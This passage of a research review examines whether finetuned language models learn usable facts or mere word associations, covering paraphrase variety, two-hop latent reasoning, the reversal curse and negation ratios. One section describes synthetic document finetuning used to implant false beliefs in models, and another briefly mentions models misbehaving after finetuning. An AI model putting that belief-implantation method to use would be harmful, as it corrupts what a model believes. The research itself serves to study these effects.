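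*Hubble* (2025), a later paper that built a set of models for research on memorization, applied the same requirement. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase short biographies and accepted a version only if it contained every biographical attribute. Models trained on the paraphrases did not generalize to the original wording, but the researchers could still extract personal facts from them, with 89% accuracy in one test. The facts survived the change of wording, as did the link between each name and its attributes, which the check guaranteed.

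### Which kinds of variety matter

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, distinguished repeating a fact from applying it. They finetuned small Qwen3 models on invented facts, for example that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training data repeated the fact in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. The test included questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

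Each answer received a strict and a lenient grade. Strict grading required the right conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted answers that only stated the fact about −10 °C. After training on the repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often recited the fact without answering the question. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

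The varied examples included consequences of the fact, so they could have taught the models some of the conclusions directly. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by training on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve how well the models applied the fact, so it is unlikely that they only needed more training.

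This is better evidence for varying the wording than the chatbot averages are, because it compares recitation and application for the same facts. Word association could also help a model answer the vessel question, since "Zorvathine" and "melts" presumably appeared together in most of the training examples. But they also appeared together in the repeated statement, and models trained on that statement did worse. If association explains the difference, rewording must have let the model use the association outside the sentence in which it learned it.

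Training on repeated statements may also make a model forget facts it learned earlier. When the researchers taught a model 20 facts in sequence, it later answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if each fact was taught with a repeated statement, compared with 46% if each was taught with varied examples. A further experiment showed that the training data for the later facts accounted for almost all of this difference. Where the model had lost an earlier fact completely, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a later one. It seems to have learned to give the latest sentence in reply to almost any question. O'Neill and colleagues point out that training on one repeated sentence also changed the weights more than training on varied examples, and they did not control for this. Some of the benefit of variety may therefore come from smaller changes to the weights.

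How much variety a model needs probably depends on the test. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy on questions about a set of companies rose with the number of paraphrases per fact but began to level off at around three. For harder questions, changing a text's purpose seems to matter more than changing its phrasing.

Lee and colleagues tested this with 36 documents that were too recent for OLMo-2 to have seen, a mixture of computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared paraphrases with what they call auxiliary views, which present the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. The amount of text about each document was the same in every condition. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight model when they resumed its original pretraining with the new documents added:

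| Added text | Multiple choice, stated facts | Multiple choice, inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases added almost nothing to the original in this run, as expected with its large batches, but auxiliary views clearly helped. A stronger writing model did not produce more useful views, so the improvement probably doesn't come from extra knowledge from the writing model. In the main experiments, the smallest OLMo-2 model gained little from the views, and the advantage grew with model size.

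Lee and colleagues also counted how often the answers to their test questions appeared in each kind of text, and found them less often in the auxiliary views than in the original documents or the paraphrases. This counts against the simplest association account, in which more exposure to the answer's words produces better performance. Training on auxiliary views alone also made the exact wording of stated facts less probable than training on the originals did, even as multiple-choice accuracy rose. But Lee and colleagues did not count how often the answers appeared together with the subject of the question, so the views could have contained fewer answers overall and still linked each one to more of the questions' terms.

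### Diverse documents about one false claim

Synthetic document finetuning raises the same question at a larger scale. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant false claims, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it is true and had a language model generate 40,000 documents that fit the account.

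To measure the effect of diversity, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. The least diverse training set contained only paraphrases of the original account. Diversity made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but a large difference on indirect tests, such as estimating a bakery's budget for oven maintenance. They conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge.

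That is plausible, but diverse documents also cover more topics. A set that includes equipment manuals, safety guides and trade articles is more likely to discuss ovens that wear out faster at 450°F, and the model could then answer the budget question from a consequence that the documents come close to stating. Even without such a passage, "450°F" would appear near a wider range of words, so the model could answer more questions by word association. To separate these explanations, one could remove every document that touches on the topics of the indirect tests and see whether diverse documents still help more.

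In the same work, Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of a document matter. They started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the account in places and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude revise them to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the account, or making them support the claim more clearly and directly, improved the results substantially. Making them more realistic mattered much less. The two larger improvements could come from the model using the facts or from it repeating the text, because a document that states the claim more clearly is better evidence for the fact and probably also puts the claim's key words together more often.

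The model adopted the claim to about the same degree whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday terms lowered some scores, but this revision also changed the documents in other ways, so the reason is unclear.

All the documents agreed with each other, so the model had no reason to compare them, even if it understood that some sources deserve more trust than others. The result is therefore not a clear sign of association. In another of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and demonstrations showed which outlet was usually right. When one outlet was right 90% of the time, GPT-3 followed it in every test case for chatbots without demonstrations. GPT-3 only had to recall the description, not act on it. But both outlets' descriptions appeared in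 training, so it had learned more than which words go together most often.

Slocum and colleagues found that the number of different documents mattered mainly for implausible claims. When they kept the total amount of training fixed but repeated a much smaller set of documents, the results for plausible claims changed little. For one of the least plausible claims, reducing the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 meant that the model endorsed the claim 50% of the time instead of 80%.

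### Removing or balancing the key words

A stronger version of the chatbot experiment would also break the link between the name "Pangolin" and the word "German". Instead of using that word, the descriptions could say, for example, that Pangolin answers in the language people speak in Vienna. If the model still replied in German, a direct association between "Pangolin" and "German" could not be the reason. However, "Vienna" is itself associated with German, so the experiment might only replace one association with another.

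Removing every statement of a fact from the training data is also laborious. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a procedure for testing whether models carry facts over from English to Persian. For each fact, the researchers list the Persian forms of the subject and the object (for example, two for "Einstein" and five for "physics") and delete every sentence that contains any of the ten pairs. This can still miss indirect references. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of people and things in pretraining text, counts "the 47th president" and "he" as mentions of Donald Trump, and its results suggest that the form of a mention affects how well models learn facts.

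In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) removed co-occurring subject-object pairs from real pretraining data. They took facts that a partly trained model had got right, found the documents from one stage of its training that mentioned both subject and object, and changed them so that the two no longer appeared together. They then repeated that stage from the previous saved version of the model. Their results support a causal link between co-occurrence and factual knowledge, but co-occurrence did not fully explain that knowledge. Deleting the sentences where "Paris" and "France" appear together also deletes most statements that Paris is the capital, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the model relied on the words appearing together or that it had learned the fact from those statements.

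Researchers can also remove words from the test instead of the training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines models that misbehave after finetuning on examples of good behaviour. Rewording the test questions and avoiding the words that most strongly triggered the effect reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. Researchers have fewer words to remove from the chatbot prompts, because the only distinctive word they share with the descriptions is the chatbot's name.

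Balancing the key words is a cleaner test than removing them. Zhang and colleagues did this with invented countries and cities, and their experiment is probably the closest published one to the stronger design. In their example with real names, a passage assigns colours to London, Paris and Rome, with green for Paris, and then states that the capital of France is coloured green. All three cities appear equally often with "France", and only the relation identifies Paris as the capital. They compared these passages with ten plain templates such as "The capital city of {country} is {city}", which varied the wording but kept the country and the right city together. LLaMA 3 8B answered every simple question correctly after either kind of training. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 98.8% after the balanced passages and 58.2% after the plain templates.

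So a model can learn a fact from text in which the right answer co-occurs no more often than the wrong ones, and in this case it learned the fact in a more usable form. But predicting "green" in the balanced passages also requires the model to connect the capital with its colour, which gives it practice in using the fact. The plain templates give no such practice, which could explain part of the difference.

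A chatbot version could avoid that problem. Each document might describe two chatbots, Pangolin, which answers in German, and Okapi, which answers in French. The order of the names and languages would vary so that each name appeared equally often with both languages and equally close to them. If the model then replied in German as Pangolin and in French as Okapi, co-occurrence alone could not explain the result. The model would have to track which language each sentence assigns to each name, and doing that is most of learning the relation.

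## Testing in new formats, through aliases and in reverse

Researchers can also keep the training documents the same and change the test, for example by using a held-out format, which is a prompt whose layout or genre did not occur in the finetuning data. The new format should make the model fail if its behaviour depends on the surface form of its training text, but should affect it much less if it uses the fact.

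Berglund and colleagues gave their chatbot test in five formats. One copied the layout of the demonstrations, in which a user asks a question and the assistant first thinks and then replies out loud. The other four did not occur in training. They were the two-line prompt behind the main results, a bare script with the question on one line and the chatbot's name on the next, a question about how the chatbot would respond, and a piece of Python code that calls the chatbot as a function. These are the average scores over the seven tasks:

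| Format | ada | babbage | curie | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Plain two-line prompt | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| "How would Pangolin respond to this?" | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Bare script | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Python code | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Davinci did only slightly worse with the plain prompt than with the demonstrations' layout, and curie did better with the plain prompt, so what these models learned was not tied to a single layout. The training demonstrations used their layout only for the three extra chatbots, not for the seven under test. That layout also prompted the model to write a thought such as "I must respond in German" before replying, so some of the 0.42 may come from written reasoning, although Berglund and colleagues found no significant advantage for prompts that sometimes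 led to such reasoning.

The fall to 0.19 in Python is harder to interpret. Quokka's fixed phrase can contribute 0.14 to any of these averages, so davinci may have done little in Python beyond repeating it. That would suggest the other behaviours depended heavily on the layout. But davinci may also have been worse at these tasks in code, regardless of what it had learned about the chatbots. Its score in the same Python layout with the task stated in the prompt would distinguish these explanations.

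Another variation suggests that a change of format can disrupt recitation too. The researchers put a worked example before the prompt, showing one of the extra chatbots acting on its description, as a hint that the model should do the same. Davinci's average fell from 0.34 to 0.08 with the "How would Pangolin respond" prompt and from 0.19 to 0.05 with the Python one. At an average of 0.08, davinci gave even Quokka's phrase for at most about 60% of the queries. It may have copied the behaviour in the example instead. A low score in a new format is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to learn a fact, because the same change can suppress a phrase it has memorized.

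Success in a new format is better evidence that the model isn't just reproducing its training text, but it doesn't rule out word association. All five formats contain the chatbot's name, so a model could succeed just by associating that name with words from the training documents.

### Recalling a description and acting on it

A model might reproduce a description's content in a new format without using it. In Berglund and colleagues' recall test, which used 50 unseen prompts, even ada did as well as possible once it had enough descriptions. Adding descriptions helped the small models much less with acting as the chatbots described. Larger models needed fewer descriptions for both tasks.

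This gap is hard to explain with the simplest association account. Ada could supply the right keyword for a chatbot as reliably as davinci, yet only davinci gave antonyms and calling codes, so a link from the name to the keyword was not enough to produce the behaviour. Ada's weakness at the tasks may explain part of the gap, but a similar weakness does not explain davinci's failure with Pangolin. Davinci could write German and almost certainly could recall that Pangolin speaks it, but it never replied in German to the plain prompt.

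The gap is equally hard to reconcile with the view that davinci used the stated facts, at least for that task. A model can draw on a fact for one purpose, such as completing a sentence about Pangolin, without the fact affecting what it does as Pangolin. Recall scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the facts it was trained on.

### Reaching a chatbot through an alias

In Experiment 1c, Berglund and colleagues took the name out of the prompt. Each chatbot got two aliases. Pangolin's were its maker, a fictitious company called Latent, and a feature, its 64k context window. The experiment worked as follows:

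1. The model trained on the same 300 descriptions per chatbot as before, which link Pangolin to German.
2. It also trained on 200 documents per chatbot that link the name to the aliases, for example by recommending "the Pangolin model from Latent" to anyone who wants a 64k context window. None of these mentions the task.
3. The test prompt called the chatbot only "the AI assistant with a 64k context window" and asked about the weather.

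To reply in German, the model has to connect the alias to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. The prompt and the task description share no distinctive word. The training set also contained demonstrations for the three extra chatbots that spelled out this kind of inference. In one, an assistant with an alias reasons that it must be Barracuda, which speaks French, so it should answer in French. In the test, the models had to answer without writing out any such reasoning.

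LLaMA-13B had the best average, at 9%. The GPT-3 models scored close to zero on almost everything, but they answered in German on most inputs when the prompt was the bare script. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German answers.

Direct word association does not explain the result, because "64k" and "German" never appear in the same document. A chain of associations might explain it, since "64k" could call up "Pangolin", which could call up "German", which could lead to German text. The model would have to produce the name internally and then use it as a cue, which is more than repeating text. But it would not need to represent that Latent *made* Pangolin or that Pangolin *answers in* German. Such a chain would probably still count as out-of-context reasoning under Berglund and colleagues' broad definition, so their conclusion can be right without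 showing that the models used the facts.

The scores across tasks also give reason to doubt that the models could get from an alias to a chatbot and from there to its task. If they could, Quokka's phrase should have been the easiest success, as it was when the prompt contained the name, but only the German task had a high score. The script may have made these models tend to reply in German for any alias, which would give Pangolin a high score and all the others low ones. Counting German replies under the other chatbots' aliases would show whether this happened.

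Researchers could test whether a model uses the facts or follows a chain of associations by changing one of the relations while keeping the other words. The linking documents might state that Latent sells a rival to Pangolin, with both names as close together as before. A model that follows associations should still reply in German as Latent's assistant, even though the facts no longer support that reply.

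### Two new facts in separate documents

Later experiments make the German replies look more surprising, because finetuned models usually fail to combine two newly learned facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 sets of three names, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models how to combine the facts. The test used 243 other sets, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

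The models recalled the single facts, and they usually answered the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they could not, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the right city was no more probable than a city taken from another question. The names were invented, so the models could not have remembered the answers from pretraining.

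Two attempts to help the model combine the facts also failed. In one, the researchers trained earlier layers of the network on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces, since a model has to look up the spouse before it can look up the spouse's birthplace. In the other, they added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally partway through its computation.

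Putting both facts in the same training document did raise scores above chance. The increase may not reflect reasoning, however. As Balesni and colleagues point out, "Russ" then appears before "Showing" in the same text, so the model can learn to go directly from one to the other.

A more informative success came when a model combined a new fact with one it already knew. The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B on statements about fictional people, such as that a woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked when that language was released or who created it. Without written reasoning, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the facts about the real languages, countries and so on, so it succeeded roughly 30% of the time when it had both facts. The fictional names had never appeared with the answers, so the model could not have associated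 them directly. It also had to use the relation in the question, because the same name led to different answers for different questions. It is less certain that the model learned how the woman is related to Scala, since merely associating the two names would work equally well.

The ordinary chatbot test also combines new and old information, since Aardvark's description is new and the calling codes come from pretraining. The alias test adds a second new fact, and Balesni and colleagues' models failed when they had to combine two new facts.

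Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on small models trained from scratch on symbols. These models could combine two facts if the second had served as the second step of some other two-hop question in training. Otherwise they always failed, even though they had learned both facts. The lower layers identified the item linking the two facts. But training on single facts had mostly taught the upper layers to output an answer that the lower layers had already found, so the upper layers could not use the linking item to look up the second fact. Running the same layers a second time, a design called a looped transformer, largely solved the problem.

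Looping may not be enough under normal training, though. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' setting is simpler than ordinary text. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a looped model trained to predict every token, as language models are, answered almost no questions whose intermediate item had not appeared in two-hop training. They then built looped models that pass the intermediate item to the second loop in the form of an input word. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only to predict answers. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

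These failures are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned only word associations. A chain of associations needs the same intermediate step as a chain of facts, and the models could use the same stored facts only when they wrote that step down.

### Two-hop answers from current models

The models in those experiments are now old or very small. Evans recommends starting with Ryan Greenblatt's blog posts on the subject, which he calls a notable update on past work. In the most relevant post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2025), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought ("no-CoT").

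| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, these scores come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information, but they give the model more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

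With facts from pretraining, there is again a risk that the model has already seen the answer. Greenblatt tried to limit this by joining facts that few texts would mention together, such as a composer's age at death and the winner of a Nobel Prize. Each type of question had enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, leaving the question with one hop fewer. In a check, Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, so missing knowledge explains few of its errors. The Gemini results are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted replies with visible reasoning as wrong, and put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores at slightly under 10%.

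Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a stricter control in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They drop every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. In one of their examples, a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could answer correctly without working out the year, because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" occur together so often.

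*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026), a larger comparison, found a similar level of success in open models. It built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and kept a question only if the model knew every fact in it. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% once a chain had four hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models answered every two-hop question correctly. So they can combine facts without writing out the steps, and the difficulty is mostly in doing so with facts stored in their weights.

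Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata links two non-neighbouring items directly. This is a weaker safeguard than Yang and colleagues' control, because ordinary text contains many connections that a database lacks. For example, one of Detkov and colleagues' questions is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, which some articles about the film probably give. The memory scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

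The strongest recent results come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts, inventing many of the questions so that the model could not have trained on them, and ran each at least 20 times. The software interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. One family of questions shows the effect of lengthening a chain. Each starts from a capital whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the capital:

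| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. He suspects Astra's looped design is responsible, since looping gives a model several chances to retrieve a fact. The estimate is rough because the tests used so few questions, and he describes them as unsystematic. Still, a memorized answer or a single association would not explain why accuracy falls as the same question gets longer.

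These three tests show that current models can combine facts from pretraining without writing out the steps, and that GPT-4's low score was not a fixed limit. None of them involved finetuning, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra could combine two facts learned from separate finetuning documents. Running Balesni and colleagues' design on a model of that strength would test this directly.

### Questions in reverse

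Another way to change the test is to ask for the same fact from the other end. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the order. A further set appeared in both orders, to show the model that sentences of this kind can be turned round. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results on new prompts:

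| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the model was prompted with the description and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the training settings, the model size or the amount of data didn't help. But a model can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt, so the problem is specific to facts learned in training.

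The same researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and the developers may have trained it to avoid revealing personal information.

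A third experiment is closer to the chatbot experiments because it tests whether a model acts on an instruction from training. Some LLaMA models were trained on instructions that put a question before its answer, and others on instructions that put the answer first. Both groups also saw 1,000 worked examples of questions with their answers. On 100 other questions, which had instructions but no worked examples, accuracy was above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. So a model can fail to act on a description just because of its word order. The example texts that link Pangolin to its aliases put the alias before the name, which is the order the test requires.

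A model that can't reverse a fact may still have learned it as a fact. Berglund and colleagues call the result a basic failure to generalize, but it is also a problem for the simplest form of word association. "Daphne Barrington" and the film's title are equally close together whichever comes first, so if only closeness mattered, the title should have made her name at least a little more likely, and it didn't. What the model stored works in one direction, from the earlier words to the later ones, and could be either a one-way association or a one-way record of the relation.

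*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) suggests a theoretical explanation. It analyses a simplified model in which different blocks of weights hold the forward and reverse versions of a relation. Training on forward statements alone leaves the reverse block at zero, so the model gives the right answer to a reversed question the same score as every wrong one. This matches the result for the invented celebrities.

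Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that reversal failures don't imply mimicry in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families the text gave both directions of each relation, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For others it gave only one. In the best conditions, the models answered "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy for families where the text said only that A is the father of B. This question needs the inverse relation but keeps the order of the names, from A to B. Accuracy dropped sharply when a question reversed the names, and it dropped just as much for relations like "friend", where the reversed statement uses the same word. For facts about people's jobs, which the text gave in both orders, accuracy was almost the same in either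 order.

So the models failed because of the order of the names, not because they didn't know how "father" relates to "son". The evidence that they understood the relation is a little weaker, because if A appeared with only one other person, a model could answer any question about A by naming that person. Zhu and colleagues also tested families that were absent from training, with the forward fact in the prompt. Accuracy was again high after enough training, but they acknowledge that a model might answer some of those questions by matching names too.

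A model that passes a reversed test may have learned the fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that fix failures on reversed tests by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. These methods worked only if training explicitly required the model to predict the item that the reversed question asks for. Inside the models, the two directions seemed to be stored separately, with little sign of a shared record.

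## Measuring word association against knowledge of the fact

Researchers can change one word of a prompt and measure how much the probability of each answer changes, which gives more information than the model's chosen answer alone. Zhang and colleagues used these changes to distinguish word association from knowledge of a fact, with two ratios that require only a few short prompts.

### The comparison ratio and the negation ratio

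Both ratios start from an unfinished statement of the fact, such as "The capital city of France is". The comparison ratio divides the probability of the right answer by the probability of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as London:

comparison ratio = *p*(right answer | statement) / *p*(wrong answer | statement)

The negation ratio keeps the right answer and adds "not" to the statement:

negation ratio = *p*(right answer | statement) / *p*(right answer | negated statement)

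A model that knows the fact should have a comparison ratio and a negation ratio well above 1. A model that has only linked "Paris" to the words "France" and "capital" should also have a high comparison ratio. But its negation ratio should be close to 1, because the negated statement contains the same words and the link doesn't depend on the "not".

The table below applies the ratios to Pangolin, using invented probabilities. The statement is "Pangolin answers in", the negated statement is "Pangolin does not answer in", and French is the wrong answer.

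| Invented example | Model with only an association | Model that knows the fact |
|---|---|---|
| "German" after the statement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "French" after the statement | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "German" after the negated statement | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| "French" after the negated statement | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Comparison ratio | 60 | 60 |
| Negation ratio | about 1 | 20 |

The two models finish the plain statement with "German" equally often and differ only on the negated statement, so a recall test that looks for the keyword after the plain statement would give them the same score.

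### Direct and indirect texts about invented countries

Zhang and colleagues applied the ratios to the models they had trained on plain templates or on balanced passages. The facts concerned 20 invented countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. The templates state these 40 facts directly. The other models learned them from indirect texts, which included the passages that give each city a colour and multiple-choice questions. The questions listed the right city with three others and gave the answer as a letter.

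Zhang and colleagues report the ratios as logarithms. After finetuning on direct statements, LLaMA 3 8B had a log comparison ratio of 13.6, so the right answer was roughly 800,000 times as probable as a wrong one (assuming natural logarithms). Its log negation ratio was 0.003, so adding "not" barely changed the answer's probability. The model would finish "The capital city of Andoria is not" with "Copperton" nearly every time. After finetuning on indirect texts, the right answer was only about 8 times as probable as a wrong one, but about 30 times as probable after the statement as after its negation. LLaMA 3 70B and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

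They then tested how well the models could use the facts. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Test | Example | 8B, direct | 8B, indirect | 70B, direct | 70B, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% | 42.5% | 100% |
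| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% | 36.2% | 95.0% |
| Indirect reasoning | Which runs faster, Copperton's famous animal or Northbridge's? | 65.0% | 84.0% | 61.0% | 94.0% |
| Two hops | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% | 35.0% | 91.2% |

The models that gave the right answer a higher probability did worse on everything except the simple question, so a very confident completion is poor evidence that a model can use a fact. After training on direct statements, the larger LLaMA model did no better than the smaller one. But Zhang and colleagues trained the larger model with a method that needs less compute and adds a small set of new weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

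The multiple-choice scores are the least reliable part of the table. According to the notes on the dataset, this score is meaningless if the training texts include the multiple-choice template, and it is unclear whether the 98.8% came from a model trained without that template. For each kind of text, Zhang and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data to maximize this score.

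The reverse and two-hop questions are better evidence. Most of the direct templates for capitals put the city before the country, so a lack of practice with the reversed order can't fully explain the 52.5%. The two-hop questions require the model to combine two facts from separate texts, and a country never appears in the same text as its capital's animal. The 92.5% is surprisingly high, given that Balesni and colleagues' models did no better than chance when they had to combine two new facts. The worked examples in the prompt may have helped, and so may having only 20 animals as possible answers. But both also applied after direct statements, where the score was 38.8%.

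However, the indirect texts balance the cities only within a single passage. The right city appears in every passage about its country, while the other three cities vary at random. If those three are drawn evenly from the other 19 capitals, the right city appears with its country about six times as often as any particular wrong one. A model could therefore get a comparison ratio above 1 from association alone, even with these texts. It could not get a high negation ratio that way, which makes the negation ratio more important to the argument.

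Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 61.3% of questions that combined several facts after training on direct statements, and 74.6% after training on indirect texts. It had scored 27.4% before finetuning. On single facts, the two kinds of training gave nearly equal scores, 98.5% and 97.8%.

### Removing the finetuning layer by layer

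A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. To find out which layers held what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues reset the finetuned weights to their pretrained values one layer after another, starting from either the first layer or the last, and tested the model as they went.

After training on direct statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mostly on the changes to the middle layers. Resetting these layers had no effect on the tasks that required reasoning. After training on indirect texts, accuracy on simple questions depended on the lowest third of the layers instead. Multiple-choice accuracy depended on the lowest third after either kind of training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models store associations mainly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

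This suggested a way to improve training on direct statements by finetuning a model as usual, resetting the upper two-thirds of its layers, and finetuning it again on the same texts. The idea is that a model stops learning once it can predict its training text through associations, so erasing them gives the lower layers another chance to learn. For LLaMA 3 8B, this raised two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2% and multiple-choice accuracy from 58.2% to 71.3%. The two-hop score was still far below the 92.5% from indirect texts.

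When Zhang and colleagues allowed only the lowest third of the layers to change, the model still answered every simple question correctly, but its multiple-choice score fell to 51.2%. They attribute this to the lower layers learning associations too when the other layers cannot change. Finding that finetuning changed mostly the lower layers of some other model therefore would not show that it had learned facts.

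Resetting layers is also imprecise. Finetuning adjusts the layers together, so undoing the changes in one layer can disrupt the others even if the knowledge is not stored in that layer.

### Weaknesses of the negation ratio

A model that handled negation badly in general would have a negation ratio near 1 for every fact, including those it knew well. This is a realistic concern because language models have often done poorly on questions whose answer depends on the word "not".

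Zhang and colleagues' results partly address it. The same pretrained models had high negation ratios after training on the indirect texts, which contain no negated statements, so the models must have been able to process "not" before finetuning. But training on direct statements could have damaged this ability. Every template that named Andoria's capital affirmed the fact, so a model that saw these sentences many times may have learned to produce "Copperton" after almost any sentence about the capital.

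A simple control would measure the ratio for familiar facts in the finetuned model. If "The capital city of France is not" still made "Paris" much less likely, then the model could handle negation, and the failure would be specific to the new facts. If not, the ratio would reflect a general loss of the ability to handle negation. Zhang and colleagues use France only to explain the measure and report the ratios for invented facts.

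Even without that problem, a ratio near 1 doesn't show that a model lacks the fact. After training on direct statements, LLaMA 3 8B scored 58.2% on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 25%. It scored 38.8% on two-hop questions, where guessing one of the 20 animals would give 5%. Zhang and colleagues accept that the direct statements taught the facts weakly. The association was apparently so strong in that one sentence that it hid whatever else the model had learned. The ratio therefore measures whether the association or knowledge of the fact controls the answer to a particular prompt.

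The ratio can also be too high. Many words, such as "only" or "far", can follow "is not" but rarely follow "is". They take probability away from every candidate answer, including the right one, even if the model has learned nothing about the relation. Suppose that in the Pangolin example, adding "not" cut the probability of "German" from 0.60 to 0.12 and of "French" from 0.01 to 0.002. The negation ratio would be 5, but "German" would still be 60 times as likely as "French", as it was before.

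One could correct for this by dividing the comparison ratio after the statement by the ratio after the negated statement. The result is 1 for the model just described. For the model in the table that knows the fact, German is 60 times as likely as French after the statement but only 0.3 times as likely after the negated statement, so the result is 200. This correction removes the general effect of "not" on all the answers, but it still needs the control with familiar facts.

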